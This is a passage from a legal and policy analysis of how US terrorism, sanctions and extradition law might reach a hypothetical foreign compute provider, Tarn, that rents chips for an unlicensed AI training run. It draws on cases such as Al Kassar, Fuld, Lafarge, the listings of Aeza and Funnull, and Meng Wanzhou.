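The Congressional Research Service summarizes the definition of material support as any service or any property, tangible or intangible. The statute's examples include communications equipment and facilities, and the only exceptions are medicine and religious materials. Renting out chips is plainly a service, so prosecutors would not have to argue, as they would under the November export rule, that a chip can be transferred without moving.

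Unlike the export rule, section 2339B has no minimum amount, so renting out a single chip for an hour could support a charge. The purpose of the work also doesn't matter, as long as Tarn knows who the customer is.

But the support must go to the group itself. The Second Circuit reversed one defendant's conviction because the evidence did not show that he had provided support to a terrorist organization, as section 2339B requires. The statute's ban on supplying personnel also exempts people who advance a group's goals "entirely independently." If Tarn rents chips to a sympathizer who takes no orders from the group, prosecutors may have trouble showing that the group received anything.

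Prosecutors might then turn to section 2339A, which applies if the provider knows or intends that its support will help someone commit a listed terrorist crime. They would have to prove what the provider knew about the crime, not just about the customer. Section 2339A has no jurisdiction clause, but Doyle (2023), in *Terrorist Material Support*, thinks it probably applies abroad, at least when the law against the underlying crime does.

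A designated group would probably rent through a front company. If Tarn's managers believed the front company's story, they would not be guilty, even if they had been careless. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, but that is harder to prove than the "reason to know" that the Treasury relied on in its settlement with Adani.

Section 2339B can apply before training starts, which matters when the run lasts only six days. Prosecutors can charge a conspiracy once Tarn and the group have agreed on the contract. The Attorney General can also ask a federal court for an injunction against anyone who is about to provide support, although a foreign company with nothing in the United States could ignore the order. A bank that learns it holds a designated group's money must keep the money and report it, and the penalty for knowingly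 failing to do so can be twice the sum involved. The statute doesn't require cloud firms to report their customers.

### The jurisdiction clause

Subsection (d) sets out when American courts have jurisdiction over the crime. Its first paragraph lists six grounds, any one of which is enough:

| Ground | How Tarn's case might meet it |
|---|---|
| An offender is a US national or permanent resident | An engineer with a green card knowingly works on the group's account |
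| An offender is a stateless person who usually lives in the United States | Unlikely for a firm whose staff are all citizens of its own country |
| After the crime, an offender is "brought into or found in" the United States | A manager changes planes in Miami, or American agents fly him there |
| The crime happens at least partly in the United States | Tarn runs part of the job on a server in Virginia |
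| The crime occurs in or affects interstate or foreign commerce | Tarn buys American equipment to serve the group |
| An offender helps, or conspires with, someone whom another ground covers | Tarn arranges the contract with an American reseller |

The commerce ground might not cover a contract between two foreigners for non-American chips. In American statutes "foreign commerce" normally means trade between the United States and another country, and such a contract might not affect that trade.

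The words "brought into or found in" are much more useful to prosecutors. The manager's arrival comes after the crime and need not be connected to it. "Brought into" also prevents a man whom agents flew to the United States against his will from arguing that he wasn't "found" there. Section 2339C, the neighboring statute on terrorist financing, uses only "found in" for crimes committed abroad.

This ground doesn't cover a manager who stays in their home country, and a company can't be physically brought to the United States. Prosecutors might argue that a company is "found" wherever it does business, but Tarn may do no business in the United States.

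The second paragraph of subsection (d) may fill these gaps. It provides, without conditions, that "[t]here is extraterritorial Federal jurisdiction over an offense under this section." On a broad reading, this covers anyone in the world. But the six grounds would then be unnecessary, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. On a narrower reading, the sentence confirms that section 2339B applies abroad, which overcomes the presumption against extraterritoriality, while the six grounds determine which foreign cases it covers.

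The statute's history gives the narrower reading some support. The general sentence was already in the statute in 1996, when the crime covered only people "within the United States or subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". In 2004 Congress deleted that limit and added the six grounds, apparently to replace it.

The choice between these readings hardly matters once a manager is on trial, because anyone in an American courtroom has been brought into or found in the country. It matters more when prosecutors want to charge Tarn as a company, or to ask another government to extradite a manager who has never left their home country.

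### The constitutional limit

Even a clear statute must satisfy the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take a person's liberty without "due process of law". Some American courts read this to mean prosecutors must show a link (a "nexus") between a foreign defendant and the United States.

The leading case concerns Monzer al Kassar, a Syrian arms dealer living in Spain. Undercover agents of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) offered to buy weapons from him for the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group then on the terrorist list. They said the weapons would be used against American forces in Colombia. According to Midpage's *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), the payments came to more than €235,000. Juries convicted al Kassar and two associates of crimes including conspiring to provide material support, and they received sentences of 25 to 30 years.

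Al Kassar argued that his only link to the United States was one the DEA had invented. The Second Circuit required "a sufficient nexus between the defendant and the United States", so that the prosecution would not be arbitrary or fundamentally unfair. It held that the plan to harm Americans and American interests met this test, even though nobody in the plot had acted in the United States. It also said the defendants did not need to know they could be prosecuted in the United States, as long as they understood that their conduct was criminal and could lead to prosecution somewhere.

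Later defendants in New York had not necessarily planned to attack Americans themselves:

- Mostafa Kamel Mostafa, a London preacher better known as Abu Hamza, sent a follower to an al Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan in 2000. Britain extradited him. A judge let the charges go to trial, where prosecutors could point to al Qaeda's declared aim of killing Americans.
- Mohamed Ibrahim Ahmed, an Eritrean who had lived in Sweden, gave money to al-Shabaab in Somalia and trained with it. Nigeria arrested him and handed him to American agents, who took him to New York. He argued that he had no sufficient link to the United States, but the judge declined to dismiss the case and he pleaded guilty.
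- Jamal Yousef negotiated an arms-for-drugs deal in Honduras. He challenged both the lack of a nexus and the way he had been taken to the United States. In refusing to dismiss the case, the trial court relied partly on signs that the weapons came from an American military arsenal, according to Midpage's *United States v. Yousef* (2014).

In his appeal, Mostafa again disputed the nexus between sending his follower to Afghanistan and the United States, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The appeal is a poor guide to the present clause because he sent the follower four years before Congress removed the old limit on whom section 2339B covered.

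In Yousef's appeal, the Second Circuit did not decide whether the link was good enough either. Justia's *United States v. Yousef* (2014) explains that he had given up the nexus argument by pleading guilty. Defendants in terrorism cases often plead guilty, which is one reason there are so few appeals on this point.

A defendant's forced arrival in the United States satisfies the statute's wording, but it can hardly be the nexus the Second Circuit requires. Every defendant who stands trial is present in the United States, so if presence were enough, the test would never exclude anyone. In *Al Kassar*, the court looked at what the defendants had planned to do, not at how they reached New York.

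The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may not require a nexus, or link, between conduct abroad and the United States. When a man who had pleaded guilty to a drug-related terrorism offense brought a nexus challenge, the court declined to hold that the Constitution requires a nexus and did not decide whether due process limits the foreign reach of criminal statutes (D.C. Circuit 2019). In 2013 it had suggested that the main concern was fair warning, meaning that nobody should be punished for conduct he could not reasonably have understood to be forbidden. But a defendant in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado argued that the Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a nexus as the Second does.

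The American government has some choice between these courts. When a crime takes place entirely abroad, federal law generally puts the trial in the district where agents arrest the defendant or first bring him. If they fly Tarn's manager to Washington instead of New York, he may lose his best constitutional argument.

### Whether *Fuld* loosened the limit

In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, a civil case on how far the Fifth Amendment lets American courts reach foreigners. The plaintiffs were American victims of terrorist attacks and their families. One group had won $655.5 million from the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and the Palestinian Authority (PA), but lost it on appeal because the attacks had too little connection with the United States. Congress then passed a law treating the two organizations as having consented to such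 lawsuits if they made certain payments to imprisoned terrorists or the families of dead ones, or carried on certain activities in the United States.

The Supreme Court upheld the law. A state's courts may hear a case against an outsider only if he has "minimum contacts" with the state, partly to keep states from interfering with one another. The Court held that this rule does not bind the federal government, which has authority abroad that the states lack. The Fifth Amendment therefore allows a "more flexible" test.

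*Fuld* probably helps prosecutors, but less than it might seem to. It concerned personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant, which a criminal court normally gets from the defendant's presence in the courtroom. Al Kassar objected instead that American criminal law could not fairly apply to what he had done in Spain, and *Fuld* didn't decide that question.

The Court also did not decide how far Congress can extend federal jurisdiction. It stressed that the law named only two organizations, both with long-standing ties to the United States, and covered only claims by Americans injured in terrorist attacks, and it said it was "wary" of approving weaker links. The American government had asked the Court not to rule out territorial limits, partly because other countries might bring Americans before their own courts in the same way. Only Justice Thomas, joined on this point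 by Justice Gorsuch, went further, writing in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw that the Fifth Amendment was never understood to limit how far Congress could extend federal jurisdiction.

Prosecutors can still quote the majority's remarks about the federal government's authority abroad and cite the Court's deference to Congress and the president when they agree on foreign policy. Both would help defend section 2339B, which has a similar purpose to the law in *Fuld*.

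So far, one court has used the nexus test from criminal cases to interpret *Fuld*, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *SDNY Grapples with Fuld*. The federal court in New York did so when investors sued directors of a Chinese company listed on an American stock exchange. The post agrees with the result but warns against merging the two tests, because the nexus test concerns the reach of a statute and *Fuld* concerns the power of a court. *Accuracy and Adjudication*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, calls for constitutional limits on personal jurisdiction in criminal cases, so that a defendant's presence would no longer be enough to establish it.

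Two criminal rulings in Washington since *Fuld* have not changed the limit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued one of them in *United States v. Guanghua* (2025). Prosecutors accused the defendant of helping North Korean companies buy tobacco through 310 transactions in U.S. dollars, worth about $74 million in total. The judge allowed the sanctions and bank fraud charges because they concerned American banks and so were domestic.

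In May 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected a due process challenge in *United States v. Al-Marimi*. Al-Marimi is accused of taking part in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people, including 190 Americans. Friedrich rejected the challenge because the D.C. Circuit had never required a nexus with the United States, and she did not rely on *Fuld*. The ruling offers little guidance on harder cases, since a bombing that killed so many Americans would probably pass the Second Circuit's test too.

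### The Lafarge case

The best example of a foreign company charged under material-support law is Lafarge, a French cement maker that paid armed groups to keep its plant in northern Syria running during the civil war. In 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organizations and agreed to pay $778 million. It was the first company to face that charge, according to New Vision's *French court jails Lafarge ex-CEO for funding* (2026).

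Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty* (2026) puts Lafarge's payments to Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, an al Qaeda offshoot, at $6.6 million. The American penalty was about 118 times that amount. Lafarge was paying for access and protection, which didn't require it to share the groups' aims. Tarn would be in a similar position if it rented chips to a designated group only for the money.

Lafarge is weaker evidence that the United States can prosecute a company with no American tie. It made the payments in dollars, so some of the money probably passed through American banks, which would place part of the crime in the United States. Islamic State was also killing Americans by 2014, the last year of the payments, which would help prosecutors show a nexus. Because Lafarge pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide whether these links were enough. A company with less to lose in the United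 States might have fought the charge or never appeared.

France later prosecuted the same business. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism and violating sanctions, and fined it about $1.3 million. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and ordered his immediate detention. His lawyer said Lafont would appeal, according to The Financial Express' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria* (2026).

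The French fine was about a fifth of what Lafarge had paid the groups and a tiny fraction of the American penalty, but France could imprison the people responsible. The case also shows how widely states condemn this conduct, and Lafarge's managers could not plausibly claim that only American law forbade paying Islamic State.

### A compute-supply offense with the same clause

Suppose Congress made it a crime to provide computing power knowing the customer would use it for an unlicensed training run above 10^24 FLOP, and copied subsection (d) word for word into the new law. Tarn rents 2,000 non-American chips to a commercial developer for such a run. Nobody involved is American or a terrorist, and the contract is legal in Tarn's country. A year later, one of Tarn's managers changes planes in Miami.

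The statute would clearly apply to him. Copying the whole subsection would matter, because a reference to foreign commerce alone would probably not be enough. Judge Friedrich dismissed one charge against Al-Marimi, brought under a law against blowing up property used in "interstate or foreign commerce", because nothing in it clearly showed that Congress meant the law to apply abroad.

The constitutional argument would be harder for the government than in any of the terrorism cases, because Tarn's manager didn't plan to hurt anyone. Prosecutors could say that a dangerous model threatens people everywhere, including Americans. But in *Al Kassar* the Second Circuit relied on the defendants' aim to cause harm, which is different from creating a risk. Prosecutors would have to persuade the court that knowingly contributing to a grave danger is also enough. That argument would be fairly strong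 if the developer had announced that it was building a system it might not be able to control, but weak if the only evidence of danger was that the run had passed a numerical limit.

Fair warning would also be a problem. An arms dealer knows that selling missiles to guerrillas is a crime nearly everywhere, but a cloud manager whose own country allows him to rent out chips has no reason to think he could be prosecuted for it elsewhere. The United States could partly solve this by sending Tarn a letter that explains the law and identifies the run. If Tarn continued, its manager could no longer claim that the prosecution surprised him. But the letter would not connect his business to the United States, so he could still say it was unfair for that country to forbid it.

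*Fuld* would be of limited help. The government could point to the Supreme Court's deference to Congress and the president in that case. The manager could reply that the Court upheld a narrow law about two named organizations, but this one would cover every cloud firm in the world. He would have a reasonable chance in New York but would probably lose in Washington, at least if he had received the letter, unless the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court adopted a stricter test.

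Congress could improve the government's chances by adding a designation procedure. Officials would list developers or projects after finding that they threatened the United States, and the crime would be knowingly supplying a listed one. This would give providers clear notice and tie each case to a specific American interest. The law would still lack the broad international agreement that supports terrorism law. In 1996 Congress could cite "numerous multilateral conventions" under which states prosecute terrorist acts wherever they happen, but no treaty in force makes dangerous AI training a crime. If many countries joined a treaty that did, a provider would have much more reason to expect prosecution.

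A list also works better against groups that last for years than against a six-day training run, because officials would have to discover the project, make their findings and warn Tarn before the run ended.

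## Whether secondary sanctions reach further than criminal charges

Suppose Tarn is paid in local currency, uses chips made without American technology, serves a commercial developer and has managers who never travel. None of the criminal charges discussed so far would easily apply to its contract with the developer. American officials could still threaten to cut Tarn off from American banks and suppliers if it serves the developer, and they could carry out that threat without proving anything to a jury.

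This is a secondary sanction in the strict sense, because the contract has no connection to the United States. The Treasury also lists foreigners whose business has harmed Americans, and since 2025 it has listed several firms that rent out servers and network connections. Those listings are the closest precedent for listing a compute provider.

### How a firm gets onto the list

An asset-freezing designation under IEEPA usually goes as follows:

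1. The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat and signs an order describing whom the Treasury may list. Orders typically cover those who carry out the harmful activity, those who support it with goods, services or technology, and companies that listed people own or control.
2. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, assembles evidence that a particular firm fits the description. Some of the evidence may be secret. OFAC normally gives no warning, because the firm could move its money.
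3. OFAC publishes the firm's name. Americans must then freeze any of its property that they hold and stop dealing with it.
4. Foreign companies decide whether they still want the firm as a customer.

When a sanctioned firm owns nothing in the United States, most of the harm usually comes from how foreign companies react. Tarn's local bank has dollar accounts in New York to protect. A server maker needs American chips for its other customers, and an insurer may share its risks with American reinsurers, which could no longer pay a claim for Tarn. American software suppliers would have to stop serving Tarn at once.

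American law doesn't forbid all of these foreigners to deal with Tarn, but the Treasury can threaten to list them too. The Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, which announced the listing of the Philippine company Funnull, warns banks and others that they may face sanctions for certain dealings with listed parties. Some entries on the list also carry the words "Secondary sanctions risk", including those in OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* for people who ran the Russian hosting firm Aeza Group.

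A listing also freezes the property of any company in which listed people together own 50 percent or more of the shares. If three listed managers each owned 20 percent of Tarn, they would together own 60 percent, and Americans would have to treat Tarn as listed even if Tarn itself was not on the list.

### Freezing assets, closing bank accounts and stopping supplies

American officials have other ways to exclude a foreign firm, and these do different kinds of damage:

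| Measure | Target | What the target loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-freezing designation (Treasury) | Any foreign person or firm | Property in American hands and all dealings with Americans | Local business with anyone willing to take the risk |
| Loss of correspondent accounts (Treasury) | A foreign bank | Dollar clearing through the United States | Business in other currencies |
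| Entity List (Commerce) | Any foreign firm | Goods, software and technology subject to the EAR, unless BIS grants a license | Its bank accounts and its non-American supplies |

The best-known recent order against foreign banks is President Biden's of December 2023, which aimed to cut off supplies to Russia's war industry. It let the Treasury close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts or freeze its American assets if the bank had handled a significant transaction for that industry. The order covered payments in currencies such as yuan or lira, and it applied even if the bank didn't know whom it was serving. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the war industry to include the thousands of people and organizations listed under its main Russia order.

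An order of this kind would reach Tarn through its bank. If Tarn rented chips to a listed Russian developer for local currency, the bank would risk losing its dollar accounts by taking the money. It would probably close Tarn's account long before the Treasury acted.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts the supplies a listed firm can get. A committee of officials from several departments adds firms by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote. To list a firm, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the firm has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee could therefore list Tarn over a contract that hasn't started.

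Losing supplies would hurt Tarn more slowly than losing its bank. It could run the chips it already has for several years, except any that depend on an American software key, but it couldn't easily replace them. Without a bank, it might be unable to pay its staff next month.

### Why a listing can go where a prosecution can't

The main argument for exclusion is that it doesn't depend on catching anyone. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting firm. Bruce (2025), in *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*, explained the American decision for the State Department and complained that Russia offers "safe harbor for cybercriminals". People indicted there may never stand trial, but a sanctions listing takes effect the day OFAC publishes it.

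A listing also needs less proof than a conviction. OFAC has to show only that it had a reasonable basis for its finding, and only if the firm challenges the finding in court.

Defenders add that the United States claims no authority over Tarn. Its orders bind American banks and exporters, and a state may tell its own companies whom to serve. This argument avoids much of the dispute over whether a chip's origin is a genuine connection. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on the American embargo against Nicaragua also lends it support.

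Exclusion can also reach conduct that the criminal law does not. Under the *Atilla* ruling, hiding a deal to avoid future sanctions is not in itself an IEEPA crime. According to TURBOFAC, a commentary service on sanctions law, the same reasoning would presumably protect a foreigner who tries to avoid being listed for helping someone else. The Treasury can still list him once it finds out.

### The objection that a listing is punishment without a hearing

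The Treasury says the purpose of sanctions is "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in behavior", but that distinction would matter little to Tarn's employees. A listing could close the company, which most criminal fines would not do, and Tarn would have no chance to answer the evidence before being listed.

Tarn would have little protection under the US Constitution. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a group with a presence in the United States should normally get notice and a chance to respond before the State Department lists it as a terrorist organization. The following year the same court held that groups with no property or presence in the country had no such right. Tarn has neither, so its best protection would be ordinary administrative law. It could ask OFAC to remove it from its sanctions list, or sue and argue that the finding was unreasonable.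 If it sued, the judge might read secret evidence that Tarn could not see.

Foreign companies occasionally win such cases. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge in Washington to block a Pentagon listing that would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon had relied partly on an award that Xiaomi's founder had received from the Chinese government. But Xiaomi had the money to fight the listing and could keep selling phones during the case, whereas a small cloud firm without a bank might close before the first hearing.

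Officials could answer much of this objection by warning Tarn and giving it a deadline to end the contract. Tarn would then know what officials objected to and could avoid the penalty. But a deadline of more than six days would let the developer finish the run.

A warning wouldn't answer the objection from Tarn's country. The orders may be addressed only to Americans, but they are meant to make a foreign firm follow a rule that its own legislature never adopted. Critics regard this as an indirect way of claiming the same authority. They have a better case when the United States threatens everyone who trades with Tarn than when it only stops its own trade with Tarn.

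Officials may also use their lists for political ends. In October 2026 Dutch police seized an Amsterdam server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian provider of online services to left-wing groups. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government*, the United States says those groups included Antifa, which the Trump administration has designated a terrorist organization. A police spokesperson said that a copy of the server would go "straight to America". Police rather than a bank acted against the provider, so this is a case of cooperation between governments rather than exclusion, but it shows how an American decision about a customer can cause trouble for the foreign firm that hosts it.

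### Foreign hosting firms on the Treasury's list

Most of the hosting firms that the Treasury has listed since 2025 are "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints and police requests. The first was Zservers, which the Treasury alleged had given the ransomware group LockBit access to servers designed to resist law enforcement (Associated Press, 2025). Britain sanctioned Zservers too, along with six of its members and a British front company, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*. Willkie (2025) notes that Australia, which also sanctioned the firm, had never before imposed cyber sanctions on suppliers of network infrastructure.

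The Treasury then sanctioned Funnull in May 2025. It said the company bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them for fake investment websites. American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million. The formal ground for the sanctions was that Funnull had given material or technological support to the fraud, or supplied goods or services for it.

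In July 2025 the Treasury listed Aeza Group, whose customers allegedly included ransomware gangs, password thieves and an online drug market. *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* bases the listing on Aeza being responsible for, complicit in or engaged in the harmful activity, which is a stronger ground than in Funnull's case. The Treasury also listed four of Aeza's leaders because of their positions, including the technical director, which might worry an engineer at Tarn.

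The Treasury added Media Land, another Russian host, to its sanctions list in November 2025. In July 2026 it added First VPN Service, which had helped ransomware gangs hide their location. European police, with help from the FBI, had already taken down the service's equipment in May, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

These cases show that the Treasury will list an infrastructure firm for what its customers do, but they are weaker precedents for listing Tarn. The Treasury accused these firms of serving criminals, and the crimes had American victims. It also alleged that Funnull had altered a widely used piece of web code to send visitors to scam sites, which goes well beyond selling capacity. Tarn, by contrast, rents chips openly to a developer whose project may be legal in every country involved.

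### Criminal charges against the same kind of firm

The United States can sanction and prosecute the same company. A grand jury in Ohio indicted Media Land, a sister company and three Russians in December 2024, eleven months before the Treasury sanctioned them. The indictment stayed sealed until July 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* describes charges of computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over attacks on 42 victims in 21 U.S. states. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the defendants' links to foreign governments.

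Prosecutors had more grounds for charging Media Land than they would have for charging Tarn, because the victims and some of Media Land's servers were in the United States. They also didn't need sanctions law, since helping a customer break into a hospital's computers is a crime whether or not the customer is under sanctions.

Aeza's founders were already under arrest in Russia over the drug market when the Treasury sanctioned them. The Treasury mentioned no American charges in its announcement.

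The United States can imprison the operators of a hosting firm if it can take them into custody. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Sentenced for Providing “Bulletproof Hosting” for Cybercriminals* reports a 24-month sentence for Pavel Stassi, an Estonian whose firm's services helped criminals attack American banks and other victims between 2009 and 2015. Prosecutors can also act against property without arresting anyone. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, reports that a court let the FBI seize the internet domain of Virtualine, another bulletproof host, in October 2026. A sanctions listing therefore has the greatest advantage over criminal charges when U.S. authorities can reach neither the people nor the property.

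### What happened to the listed firms

When Britain joined in sanctioning Media Land, an official quoted in the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) predicted that this would make it harder for criminals to plan, launch and profit from their schemes. The results of the earlier sanctions listings are less encouraging.

Aeza offers the best evidence because public routing records let outsiders see part of its supply chain, namely which carriers connect its blocks of addresses to the rest of the internet. In November 2025, four months after the American listing, the security company Recorded Future (2025) found that about half of the blocks belonging to Aeza's British branch still ran through one German carrier, aurologic. The carrier's chief executive had said that Aeza Group itself was not a customer and that aurologic followed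 German law. Recorded Future accepts that aurologic may not have been breaking German law.

Those figures come from a single point in time, so they can't show how many suppliers the listing drove away. Publicity had already led one supplier to leave nearly a year before the listing. After researchers described Aeza's part in a Russian disinformation campaign, Aeza said in August 2024 that a British hosting company had ended its contract. Aeza then replaced that company with aurologic.

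Aeza also began moving its American internet addresses to a newly registered Serbian company within a day of the listing. The Treasury listed that company and other alleged fronts 20 weeks later, on 19 November 2025, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*.

Funnull's customers moved their business elsewhere. SecurityWeek's *Triad Nexus Evades Sanctions to Fuel Cybercrime* reported in 2026 that the fraud network that had relied on Funnull was operating again, blocking visitors from American addresses and expanding in Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian markets. If the aim was to protect Americans from fraud, the sanctions listing may have partly succeeded. The same result would be a failure for AI training, because a dangerous model is still dangerous if it was trained for a different market.

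Sanctions can also fall short within Western countries, because a company can follow the sanctions list only if it recognizes a listed customer. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* warned in 2025 that many Western businesses might still hold accounts for Funnull's listed administrator.

Other countries' sanctions lists can close part of the gap. Vejnbender (2025) wrote in December 2025 that Europe, where Aeza had run servers, had not yet acted against it. The European Union listed Media Land on 13 July 2026, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026). A German carrier that kept serving Media Land after that date would risk a penalty under European law as well as US disapproval.

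Moving an AI data center is much harder than moving a web host. Aeza mainly needed new paperwork and a carrier, while Tarn would have to transport or replace 2,000 scarce chips. But Tarn could transfer its chips to a new owner on paper and leave them running where they are, so a listing alone would not interrupt the work.

### Why banks turn away lawful customers

Banks have far more to lose from American sanctions than a host like Aeza does, and they often refuse business that American rules allow. This over-compliance happens mostly because a risky customer can bring in less than the bank expects to lose by keeping it. Tarn's chips earn about $35 million a year. If its bank makes 0.1 percent on those payments, it earns $35,000 a year from Tarn. Suppose losing its dollar accounts would cost the bank $50 million. Keeping Tarn then makes sense only if it adds less than about a one in 1,400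 chance of that loss each year. Estimating that risk might itself cost the bank more than $35,000 in legal fees.

Large companies make the same calculation. The French oil company Total left a gas project in Iran in 2018, after the United States decided to restore its secondary sanctions. The project was legal in France, but Total said American banks took part in more than 90 percent of the company's financing. Many foreign banks also refused payments for food and medicine bound for Iran, even though American rules exempted those goods.

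After the December 2023 order, banks in Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates delayed or rejected many payments linked to Russia, including some for ordinary civilian goods. This is good evidence that the threat changed behavior in countries that had not joined the sanctions, but weak evidence that it stopped military trade, since a determined supplier can look for a smaller bank with no American accounts.

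Over-compliance by banks would give American officials more reach over compute providers than any rule the officials wrote. If officials threatened banks with secondary sanctions over one kind of training run, some banks might drop every small cloud firm with customers the banks couldn't identify. Universities and hospitals that rent from those firms would also suffer. Large American cloud companies might gain the small firms' customers, which would make the policy look self-serving.

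### What the threat would do to Tarn

OFAC couldn't simply reuse the cyber order behind the hosting cases, because that order covers harmful activity such as theft through computer networks, not model training. The president would need to declare forbidden training abroad an emergency and let the Treasury list anyone who supplies computing power for it. He could do this in a day, without Congress. Commerce could put Tarn on the Entity List under its existing rules.

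Either threat would work best before Tarn signs the contract. The six-day run would bring in $576,000, but Tarn could probably earn most of that by renting the chips to someone else. For the small difference, it would be risking a business that takes in 60 times the contract's price each year. A sensible manager would turn the developer away even if he thought a listing unlikely and his lawyers assured him that the contract was legal everywhere.

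Once the run has begun, the threat of sanctions is much weaker, because the chips would keep working after OFAC added Tarn to its sanctions list. A listed firm also has less reason to cooperate, because it has already suffered the penalty. Officials would have to offer Tarn something in return, such as prompt removal from the list if it shut off the customer and handed over its records.

Secondary sanctions are weakest against a provider that doesn't need American banks or suppliers. Suppose a state-owned bank with no dollar business handles all of Tarn's payments, its chips come from a Chinese factory that uses no American tools, and its government insures the building. If Tarn were listed, it would lose some foreign customers and little else. Few small cloud firms are in that position today, but exclusion gives them and their governments a reason to reduce their dependence on American banks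 and suppliers. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and has since become one of Nvidia's main Chinese rivals in AI chips.

A government that wanted the finished model could also protect Tarn deliberately by paying its staff, supplying its electricity and ordering local banks to keep its accounts open. Blocking laws, which forbid companies to comply with foreign sanctions, are a milder response. The United States would then have to threaten that country's banks, including some that do far more American business than Tarn does, and accept the damage to its own trade.

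## Whether the prosecuting state can get the defendant, the evidence and the money

An American grand jury can charge Tarn's managers without the consent of Tarn's country. To convict them, prosecutors need the managers in an American courtroom and proof of what they knew. To collect a fine, prosecutors need something that Tarn owns. The managers, the evidence and the assets are probably all in Tarn's country, where American agents may not arrest, search or seize.

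A federal criminal trial generally can't begin without the defendant. A company can appear through a lawyer, and since 2016 federal rules have let prosecutors serve a summons on a foreign company abroad. If the company ignored the summons, the judge could take any action that American law authorizes, but that probably doesn't include trying a company that never appeared.

A charge has some effect even if no trial follows. An indictment doesn't expire, so a manager charged at 35 might spend the rest of his career avoiding the United States and any country that would hand him over. That burdens someone who sells computing power internationally far more than an engineer who never travels.

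### Extradition and the Meng case

The usual way to bring a defendant from abroad is extradition. The United States sends a request under a treaty, a court in the other country checks whether it meets the legal conditions, and a minister usually makes the final decision. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia or Taiwan. Some countries that do have one, including France and Germany, won't send their own citizens to the United States. If Tarn were in such a country, its managers would be safe from extradition at home, but they could be arrested and extradited if they travelled to Canada.

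Most treaties also require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The best-known recent test concerned Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. Canadian police arrested her at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors said that in 2013 she had misled an HSBC banker in Hong Kong about Huawei's control of Skycom, which operated in Iran.

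Meng's lawyers argued that this was really a sanctions case. Under Canadian law, fraud requires a deception that causes a loss or the risk of one. HSBC was at risk only because it might be penalized under American sanctions, and Canada by then had no comparable sanctions on Iran. They said that if the same meeting had taken place in Canada, the bank would have risked nothing and Meng would have committed no crime.

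In May 2020 Justice Heather Holmes of the Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected this argument. She asked whether the essence of the alleged conduct was a crime in Canada, and concluded that lying to a bank in a way that puts it at risk of loss is fraud there. American sanctions helped explain why HSBC was at risk, but Canada didn't need to have the same sanctions.

This reasoning gives prosecutors a way around another country's refusal to adopt American sanctions, as long as the defendant lied about them. Other countries' courts need not follow it. If a court in Tarn's country did, it would probably treat these charges differently:

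| What prosecutors say Tarn's managers did | Would it be a crime in Tarn's country? |
|---|---|
| Lied to a bank or supplier about the customer | Probably, because nearly every country punishes fraud |
| Knowingly supplied a terrorist group | Usually, if the country also treats the group as terrorist |
| Openly served a developer that only the United States has sanctioned | Probably not |
| Rented 2,000 H100s to a Beijing developer without an American license | Probably not, unless the country has a similar export rule |

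A provider that serves a forbidden customer openly may therefore be harder to extradite than one that hides the contract. Singapore's position is consistent with this. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that the government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but Singapore does prosecute fraud, as its server cases show.

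Meng was not extradited to New York, even though the court ruled against her on dual criminality. She spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver, and Holmes never made a final ruling on her extradition. In September 2021 Meng reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors postpone a case and drop it if the defendant keeps certain promises. She acknowledged making untrue statements to the bank and flew home to China.

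Canada bore much of the harm from Meng's arrest. China detained two Canadians nine days later and released them when she left. A government that receives an American extradition request for one of Tarn's managers might expect similar treatment if the developer were an important Chinese company.

### Which defendants American agents have caught

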